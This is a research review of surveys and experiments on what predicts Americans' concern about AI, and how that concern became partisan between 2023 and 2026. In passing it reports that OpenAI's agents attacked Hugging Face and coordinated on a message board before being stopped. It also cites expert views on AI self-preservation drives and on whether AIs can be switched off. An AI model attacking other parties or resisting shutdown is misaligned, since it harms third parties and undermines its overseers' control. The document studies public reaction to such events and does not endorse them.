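The third row hardly changes because the model also uses expected benefits to predict support for using AI, and those expectations already reflect people's values. In the other rows, the values add between 12 and 15 percentage points, which is a lot for this field. However, one of the four values is a dislike of new technology, and people who think technology has become dangerous will naturally expect less good from AI. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from those of individualism and egalitarianism, so only part of the increase can be attributed to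 worldviews.

Older and more conservative respondents were more hesitant about using AI but less supportive of government regulation. Some of them may therefore see a danger in AI without calling for anyone to act on it.

The same survey went to 425 students finishing an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programs. Most worked in technical jobs, though only about 12 percent worked directly in AI. On a five-point scale, their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's. Their career interest in technology does not seem to fully explain this gap, because they were slightly less likely than the public to think that AI recommendation systems benefit society, even though such systems make technology companies a great deal of money. The students were also younger, richer, less distrustful of technology and more often male (81 percent) than the public, and these traits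 predict support for AI in any case. They favored government regulation about as much as the public did.

### Conservatives and AI before ChatGPT

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, reported five survey experiments that linked conservatism to distrust of AI. In the first, 400 people recruited online read that AI might put many people out of work and might one day develop its own goals and hurt humans. They then rated the risks of relying on it. People one standard deviation more conservative rated the risk of driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, and the risk of medical AI 0.14 higher. For AI in general, the closest of the three questions to AI misbehavior, the difference was 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

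In the second experiment, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. More conservative people trusted it slightly less with serious tasks such as flying a plane (a coefficient of −0.04), and no less with trivial ones such as recommending music. The third experiment, with 502 people, found a larger difference in how risky a driverless car seemed, but again none for music recommendations. In the last two, Castelo and Ward failed to win conservatives over to AI in healthcare with arguments chosen to suit conservative values, such as the need to reduce disease.

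These findings are now mainly of historical interest. They concern willingness to rely on AI for particular jobs, and a conservative who distrusts a driverless car may just prefer to drive. In the October 2025 survey, Travis M. found that being socially, economically or generally conservative did not predict overall concern about AI. Conservatives were somewhat less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). Cultural theory predicts selective fears like these, but politics had no noticeable relationship with concern about the other 14 problems.

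### Trust in companies and government

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked American adults in mid-2023 whether they supported slowing AI development and whether they supported banning some kinds of AI, such as systems smarter than humans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,099 people's answers. Demographics, politics and exposure to AI explained 8 percent of the variation in support for slowing down and 6 percent for bans. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI systems raised these figures to 28 and 20 percent, and then adding perceived risk raised both to 46 percent.

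People who trusted AI companies more supported restrictions less. One standard deviation more trust was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing down AI and 0.11 less support for bans. Trust in AI systems, such as chatbots and robots, had a stronger relationship, at nearly 0.4 for both policies. People who distrusted the companies also tended to see more risk in AI (the correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.39). This fits the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which most people who distrusted AI leaders were also worried about AI.

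The result for government is harder to interpret. After accounting for people's other answers, Bullock and colleagues found that those with more trust in government were more supportive of slowing down AI (a coefficient of 0.23) and of bans (0.20). Without that adjustment, there was almost no relationship. People who trust the government also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies goes with less support for both policies. Two of the three questions in the measure of trust in government also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone who thinks regulation would work is more likely to want it. Using only the question about trust, the researchers found that both coefficients fell to 0.09.

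Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI down (0.49) and for bans (0.59). The measure combined four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But this hardly explains why people are alarmed, because it shows only that those who think AI is dangerous usually want to restrict it. People also answered everything in one sitting, so the results can't show whether distrust makes them see danger or the reverse.

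### Gender, age, use and knowledge

The most consistent demographic finding is that women are slightly more concerned about AI than men. In Castelo and Ward's first experiment, women rated AI's risks 7 to 11 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale. In the AIMS data, women were more supportive of slowing AI down and of bans.

Travis M. tested twelve traits together, including age, education, income, class, religion and politics. Only being a woman and describing oneself as spiritual had notable effects, and both were small. Together, the twelve traits explained 8 percent of the variation in overall concern. That figure overstates their influence, because twelve meaningless traits would explain about 3 percent by chance in a sample this small.

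Older people in the AIMS survey were slightly more supportive of restrictions, but age did not predict concern in the Clearer Thinking study.

Evidence on how using AI relates to alarm about it is limited. In the AIMS survey, people who more often encountered AI systems and news or stories about AI were less supportive of slowing down AI (coefficient −0.16). The relationship disappeared when Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust. Familiarity with AI may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

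Travis M. found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. Only ten participants called themselves experts and only one claimed to know nothing, which is too few to conclude much about either extreme. In a small experiment within the study, about half the participants read one-sentence definitions of the 16 problems, and the rest read longer descriptions with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, on a scale from 0 to 4. Travis M. treats this as no effect because it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference isn't far below the effects Coppock found for articles and videos, and a study of 403 people is too small to rule out an effect of that size.

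### Kinds of worrier

People worry about AI in different ways, which an average can hide. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for these differences in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 Americans from August 2024. They used latent class analysis, which groups people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. Six of the nine questions they used covered concerns about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The others covered excitement about AI, trust in it, and regulation.

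| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, with about half not at all or not too concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |

The people in this survey most likely to dismiss a report of AI misbehavior are probably in the first group, where 44 percent were more excited than concerned about AI. But none of the questions were about AI acting against its makers' intentions. Someone in the "Extreme Alarm" group may be terrified of fake videos and still think that an AI breaking its instructions is science fiction.

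Three of the groups that Rafe and colleagues call qualitatively distinct seem, from the table, to differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat," "very" or "extremely," which looks more like three levels of the same worry. The Clearer Thinking data support the same interpretation, since a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in answers about 16 quite different problems.

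Gender, age, race, party and ideology do little to predict which group someone is in. Together they scored 0.025 on a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value. Relative to being a Concerned Pragmatist, men had about twice the odds that women did of being in the least concerned group. People over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be at either extreme. Black respondents had 40 percent higher odds than white respondents of being in the Extreme Alarm group. Republicans had 20 percent higher odds than Democrats of being in that group, but more conservative people had slightly lower odds after accounting for party.

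The most alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving and drivers distracted by phones as worse problems in their communities than other groups did. This fits Sjöberg's finding that people who rate one risk highly tend to rate others highly too. Rafe and colleagues see it as support for cultural theory, which fits less well. Some of the people most alarmed by a report about AI may therefore be people who rate most risks highly.

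### A tool or an agent?

None of these predictors touches on what people think AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put that question to specialists. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the results for five of them:

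| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
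| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, and tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people held a mixture of these views. More than three quarters thought researchers should be concerned, so some of those who considered the risks overstated must still have taken them seriously.

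The three professions agreed most about whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and much less about whether people can always turn it off. Both sides of the second question can cite the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did stop its agents, but only long after one of its teams had noticed their message board.

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 23 percent knew scalable oversight that well. People familiar with these ideas were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of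 those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less inclined to think the risks were overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23.

Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. It is also plausible that skepticism causes the unfamiliarity, because people who think the whole idea is silly have no reason to read the literature in which these terms appear. The safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most, know the vocabulary and are worried, so they may account for some of the correlation. Greater knowledge of AI probably goes with greater alarm only when it is knowledge of the arguments for alarm. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine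 learning concepts, and in the Clearer Thinking survey general knowledge of AI made no difference.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and no passage clearly raised it more than the others. Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust and that people may be defensive about them. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so even a moderate effect would probably have gone undetected.

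### Goals and feelings

Critics of words such as "rogue" and "escaped" suspect that people become frightened because they imagine a mind inside the machine. But crediting AI with a mind can mean believing that it can plan and act, or believing that it can feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews research on both and finds that people credit AI more with planning and acting than with feeling. In one study, people rated each of several machines, from a robot vacuum cleaner to the human-like robot Sophia, as less able to feel than a human fetus and less able to act than a frog. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) also distinguishes acting independently from having feelings, and each may affect how people respond.

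The surveys suggest that alarm depends more on people's beliefs about AI's goals than on their beliefs about its feelings. Among Field's experts, those who expected AI to develop drives of its own tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. 57 percent thought that some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about, but this belief was largely unrelated to their other views. In the Clearer Thinking survey, the possibility that AI might suffer was the least worrying of the 16 problems, and the only one with an average below "somewhat concerned."

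### Do partisans excuse their own side?

If people protect their group when they judge evidence, they should judge their own party less harshly when it misuses AI. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, predicted that partisans would discount bad news about their own side. They then tested this in June 2024 with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Participants read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, about Republican candidates doing the same, or nothing.

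Both Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception were more likely than the comparison group to say it broke campaign norms, but they didn't rate the party any lower. Jungherr and colleagues interpret this to mean that partisans disapprove in principle, but loyalty keeps them from penalizing their party. Loyalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because independents didn't rate either party lower, and partisans didn't rate the opposing party lower. Perhaps people already expected politicians to behave this way, or one short text was too little to change an opinion formed over years.

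People's opinion of AI did change. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,985 people, 38 percent of those who had read about deceptive campaigning agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing. In the partisan experiment, Democrats became more supportive of such a ban whichever party was to blame.

This experiment is better evidence about cause than any of the surveys, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. Of the evidence here, it also comes closest to testing a report of AI misbehavior, although the candidates were the ones deceiving people and the AI did what the candidates wanted. Some readers responded to a story about dishonest politicians by wanting to stop AI, so Floridi and Newport may be wrong to assume that blaming humans for an incident would make the public less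 afraid of the technology.

### How much the predictors explain

The table brings the findings together. Coefficients are in standard deviations unless it says otherwise.

| Predictor | Direction | Size | Quality of evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion, distrust of technology | The first three go with support for AI, the last with opposition | 12 to 15 points of variation together, on most questions | Large survey, but from 2021 (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | AI in general |
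| Conservatism | More perceived risk by 2021, no overall difference in 2025 | 0.08 to 0.27 in 2021 | Online samples (Castelo and Ward; Travis M.) | Uses of AI, then AI in general |
| Trust in AI companies | Less support for restrictions | 0.11 to 0.27 | National survey, one point in time (Bullock and colleagues) | AI in general |
| Trust in government | More support for restrictions | 0.09 to 0.23 after adjustment, near zero before | Same survey, disputable measure | AI in general |
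| Perceived risk | More support for restrictions | 0.49 to 0.59 | Same survey, overlaps with what it predicts | AI in general |
| Being a woman | More concern | Small | Several surveys agree | AI in general |
| Age | Mixed | Small | Surveys disagree | AI in general |
| Exposure to AI | Less support for slowing down | 0.16, and none after adjusting for trust | One survey | AI in general |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | None found | Correlation of −0.06 | Few experts or novices (Travis M.) | AI in general |
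| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Less likely to call the risks overstated | Correlation of −0.23 | 111 experts, low response rate (Field) | Advanced AI |
| Reading about deceptive uses of AI | More support for a ban | 9 percentage points | Randomized experiment (Jungherr and colleagues) | People misusing AI |

No row concerns a report of an AI acting against its developers' intentions.

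Even for general concern, most of the variation remains unexplained. Demographics and politics explain at most 8 percent of it in both the AIMS and Clearer Thinking surveys. Using age, sex, income and politics to guess a stranger's level of concern would reduce the average error by only about 4 percent compared with guessing the national average every time. Adding trust raises the explained share to between 20 and 28 percent in AIMS. Adding perceived risk raises it to 46 percent, although perceived risk is nearly the same thing as the attitudes it is supposed to explain. Some of the unexplained variation is noise from people answering similar questions inconsistently, which by the usual measure accounts for about a fifth of all the variation in the AIMS answers. The rest presumably comes from things these surveys did not measure well, such as what people have read and whom they listen to.

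## Is concern about AI becoming partisan?

In surveys from 2023 and October 2025, party and ideology were weak predictors of how worried Americans were about AI. By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to fear that AI would end humanity, although three years earlier conservatives had been slightly more worried. Other risks have also become partisan. Once people treat an opinion about a risk as a sign of which side someone is on, changing that opinion hurts a person's standing with their own side.

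### How a danger becomes partisan

Hepatitis B and HPV are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and each has a vaccine, but only the HPV vaccine caused a national political fight. In a 2013 article in *Science*, Kahan attributed the difference to how each vaccine reached the public.

Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. In Kahan's account, public health agencies then made most of the decisions, politicians paid little attention, and parents heard about the vaccine from their pediatricians. More than 90 percent of children got it, even while Americans were arguing about the HPV vaccine.

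Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, won fast approval in 2006 for use in girls only and lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. As a result, parents learned about the vaccine through a dispute over teenage sex, parental authority and government compulsion. Many first heard of it from political news, where people they already liked or disliked had taken sides. Kahan argued that slower approval for both sexes, with health officials rather than legislators deciding who should get the vaccine, would probably have avoided the fight.

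Two vaccines are weak evidence for a general theory, and these two also differ in the age at which children get them. Babies usually get the hepatitis B vaccine, while children get the HPV vaccine at around 11 or 12, when parents are more likely to think about sex. Some parents might have objected to the HPV vaccine even if neither Merck nor a legislature had been involved.

Kahan, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2017 experiment by describing the same danger in different ways. The danger was Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Americans who read a neutral account of Zika reacted in much the same way whatever their cultural worldview. When the account linked the spread of Zika to global warming, egalitarian communitarians became more alarmed than hierarchical individualists. When it linked the spread to illegal immigration instead, hierarchical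 individualists became more alarmed than egalitarian communitarians.

The experiment measured people's reactions right after reading, so it doesn't show how long such a division lasts. But it does show that people with the same values can either worry about a risk or dismiss it, depending on which existing dispute the risk is linked to. AI could be linked to several. A story about billionaires, inequality and the electricity that data centers use would probably worry the left more, while a story about coastal elites replacing truck drivers would probably worry the right more.

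### The reversal

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to choose "more concerned" since 2021. In June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats.

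Some of that change must have come from Republicans becoming less worried. In 2023, 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so nearly everyone is in one of the two groups. Republicans were the more worried group in 2023, so their figure must have been above 52 percent before it fell to 50 percent in 2025.

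Fears about human survival were similar in both parties in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov has also asked a more personal question, which is how concerned people are that AI might wipe out humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share who were concerned in each ideological group:

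| | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 | +17 | +20 |

The gap between liberals and conservatives shifted by 20 points from 2023 to 2026, and 19 of those points came from changes in liberals' answers. If each poll included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points, so it could explain the 2023 gap but almost certainly not the 2026 one.

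Conservatives' views hardly changed, so this was not belief polarization. More than four in ten are still concerned that AI could end humanity, about the same as in 2023, so the 17-point gap does not mean that conservatives have stopped worrying.

The reputations of AI companies have shifted in the same direction. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which asks Americans to rate well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Meta, X and the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Forty-four percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

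Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may have left Republicans with less goodwill toward Anthropic than toward other AI companies. If so, people are responding to political alliances in Washington at least as much as to the technology, which is much the same at both companies.

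### Polls that show agreement

Other recent polls found the parties close together. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. In its survey of 2,519 adults, 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans gave one of the top two ratings for how risky AI will be for society. Age made a bigger difference, with 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 giving those ratings, compared with 44.1 percent of people over 65. The report came out in June 2026, but the survey took place in October 2025.

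Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, the first in February and March 2026 and the second in June and July. The share of Democrats who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 45 to 41 percent, and the share of Republicans from 38 to 36. The parties were more than 20 points apart both times on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

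The same surveys show Democrats and Republicans moving in the same direction on data centers. Over about four months, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, and the gap between the parties narrowed slightly. Data centers had become an issue in several political races by then, so political attention doesn't always drive the parties apart.

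An October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found both agreement and division between the parties. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

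CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A national majority can hide a large partisan gap. If two parties were the same size, and 75 percent of one and 45 percent of the other were worried, the national figure would be 60 percent. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 percent concerned about human survival is harder to reach without many people in both parties being concerned.

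YouGov asked about the speed of development twice within a few months. In YouGov (2026), a poll from late May and early June, the parties were 5 points apart. By YouGov's July poll they were 12 points apart, with Republicans down 10 points and Democrats down 3. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) then found a 24-point gap in September on whether the risks of AI are very serious. The table puts these results in order of date:

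| When | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 2025 | High risk for society (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| February–March 2026 | Negative effect on the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| February–March 2026 | Too little regulation (same survey) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
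| May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June–July 2026 | Negative effect on the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| June–July 2026 | Too little regulation (same survey) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| July 2026 | Advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| September 2026 | Risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| October 2026 | Developing too fast (Fortune) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

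### Why the polls disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Hardly anyone opposes keeping AI under human control, so the parties can't differ much when asked how important it is. They can differ much more on regulation, because many Republicans dislike regulation whatever it applies to. The Annenberg gap of more than 20 points on regulation is therefore weak evidence that the parties differ in their fear of AI, particularly since the same people differed by only 5 to 7 points on whether AI would harm the country.

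Some survey questions also lead people to judge whoever is in power. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, while Republicans were divided. A Democrat who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking partly of a Republican president who opposes slowing it down.

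The "very serious" question identifies people who are strongly worried, while the Wisconsin ratings of risk to society use a lower threshold. Two groups can be equally likely to see a serious danger but differ in how many people feel strongly about it.

Comparing ideologies usually produces a larger gap than comparing parties, because parties include moderates. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats are liberal, 60 percent of Republicans are conservative, and half of the remaining members of each party are concerned about AI ending humanity. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in the September figures would then become a gap of about 10 points between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov found a similar gap between parties in a separate survey about whether any technology, not only AI, might end humanity, with 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned.

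Another drawback of ideological labels is that people can change them. In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders describes how American party leaders drew apart from the 1970s to the 1990s, after which voters could see which party matched their existing views and moved to it. The gap on AI could similarly widen without anyone changing their opinion of AI. If young people who fear it have started calling themselves liberal, average concern among liberals rises. YouGov's published percentages can't separate this from liberals changing their minds, though a 19-point rise in three years seems too large to come mainly from relabeling.

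The size of the partisan gap depends most on when the poll was taken. The polls that found almost no difference between the parties on the danger itself are from 2025. The second Annenberg wave ended on July 19, 2026, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the widest gaps on the speed and seriousness of AI come from September and October. The evidence is imperfect because only a few pollsters repeated a question, and the increase in the gap from 5 to 12 points on YouGov's question about speed could be chance. But the extinction question had the same wording in the earlier and later polls, and its gap is too wide to be sampling error.

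### Why AI was slow to divide people

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues warned in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024) that AI could become as divisive as trade and immigration. They based this on a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, conducted in November 2023 according to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026). They asked respondents how they thought AI would affect jobs, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them.

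The researchers sorted the answers into four types. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Borwein and her colleagues reported in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that these beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. Magistro adds that Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration.

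The beliefs also followed party lines. In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic, and Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. By the summer of 2026, the pattern had reversed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 66 percent of Democrats expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 50 percent of Republicans.

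When the study appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) summarized its main conclusion as a warning that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. That warning has held up well. The survey was less useful for predicting which party would end up more worried, which suggests that people's beliefs in 2023 were loosely tied to their politics. Magistro now plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months to see whether such beliefs change differently by party, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

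In the fall of 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI had not yet become a polarizing issue (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned some to read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted lower wages and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined elements of both. A comparison group read no statement.

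Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. In the comparison group, 64 percent said yes. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic statement swayed people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one increased worry about jobs mainly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between people on the left and right. This fits Coppock's finding that arguments tend to move different groups in the same direction.

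Participants could also sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none. About 45 percent of the comparison group were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement made no clear difference. Only about 3 percent of all participants signed on the website, and about half of those signatures were for the balanced petition.

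Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from AI as an issue, which barely featured in their leaders' Facebook posts or their election platforms. They call the public's position generally moderate, and on average none of the statements increased support for the optimistic or the pessimistic petition. But "moderate" is a generous description, because 29 percent of the comparison group chose one of those two petitions and only 16 percent chose the balanced one.

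This is a good explanation of 2024, but the experiment tested only arguments and left out cues from political elites, which are most likely to divide people. Its politician had no name or party, and all three statements ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced." An American who read the optimistic statement couldn't tell whether Republicans or Democrats were supposed to agree with it. The effects on policy views had also disappeared by a follow-up about two months later, whereas a president can repeat his message every week.

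Some participants did become more divided, although the average doesn't show it. Among those over 65, the pessimistic statement increased willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. All of the statements were about work, not events such as an AI system escaping control, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people react to reports of AI misbehavior.

### The dispute of September 2026

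Republican leaders had begun signaling that they wanted light regulation of AI well before the fall of 2026. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how they twice tried and failed to attach a ban on state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then signed an executive order telling two officials to propose a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies.

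In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the fear of human extinction from AI into the news. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. A Republican president had now taken a side on a simple question, which gave ordinary voters a much clearer signal than any they had in 2024.

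Each side also accused the other of campaigning for its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. Left-wing writers such as Richard Seymour also treated the September warnings as a sales pitch. On the other side, Toscano and Stone describe Sacks as a billionaire AI investor and note that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI, released its own policy proposal shortly after Trump's order.

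Each accuser has something at stake. Sacks was defending his own administration's policy, and lighter regulation benefits AI investors. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI less if their competitors had to slow down too. Toscano and Stone published their report with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that advocates stronger protections for families against technology companies. Seymour wrote in Jacobin, a socialist magazine that is generally critical of large corporations. These interests are a reason to check the accusations, but they don't show that the accusations are false.

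The commentators in this debate are less divided by party than the polls suggest. A conservative think tank criticized the Republican leadership's approach, and a socialist magazine played down a fear that was growing among liberals. Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust with AI. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51 percent of voters preferred the Democrats to handle AI and 46 percent the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error, and in October few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage.

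The September dispute cannot have started the partisan gap. By late 2025, according to Fox News, Democrats and liberals were already more likely than Republicans and conservatives to favor a careful pace, though majorities of every group did. YouGov also found that national concern about AI ending humanity was rising in 2025. Trump's support for the industry is a more plausible cause because it came earlier, and Axios dates the change in company reputations to the period since he returned to office.

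If liberals were reacting against Trump, we might expect conservatives to have followed him and become less worried. Their concern about extinction barely changed, but events may have raised everyone's concern at the same time. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face and other news would have raised concern by 9 points in both groups, and political signals added 10 points among liberals and subtracted 10 among conservatives. Liberals would end up 19 points more concerned and conservatives 1 point less, as YouGov found. The same figures would appear if there were no political signals and only liberals paid attention to the news. Two polls three years apart can't distinguish these explanations.

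Democrats seem to be paying somewhat more attention to AI than Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. That difference is too small to produce a 20-point swing by itself.

Age explains little of the swing. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, and young people lean left. But if 30 percent of liberals and 10 percent of conservatives were under 30, that 13-point rise would lift the liberal average by 3.9 points and the conservative average by 1.3, widening the gap by only 2.6 points.

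Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the partisan difference in concern either. *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup's surveys of workers, found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, and that differences in education could account for the gap. If using AI mainly made people comfortable with it, Democrats should be slightly less worried than Republicans.

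### What the reversal means for theories about values

Castelo and Ward's 2021 finding that conservatives saw more risk in some uses of AI seemed to fit the idea that conservatives are wary of new things. But a lasting trait of conservatives doesn't easily explain the shift that followed. People's basic values change slowly, and it's hard to believe that liberals and conservatives swapped theirs between 2023 and 2026.

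Douglas and Wildavsky's older cultural theory predicts that egalitarians will fear AI and individualists will defend it. This fits 2026 fairly well but 2021 badly, since egalitarians in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey were more supportive of AI than other people.

Defenders of the theory can reply that in 2021, before ChatGPT, people didn't yet know how AI related to their values. Once people associated AI with a few very rich companies that had an ally in the White House, egalitarians could see which side they were on. This reply is reasonable, and it resembles Kahan and Jamieson's finding that values affected people's reactions to Zika only after a story had given the virus a political meaning.

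But with this extra step, the theory can no longer predict who will fear AI from their values alone. The prediction also depends on which political dispute AI becomes part of, and in 2023 the people studying the question most closely saw signs that Republicans would be the worried party. It is easy to say afterward that the winning story suited the values of the people who believed it.

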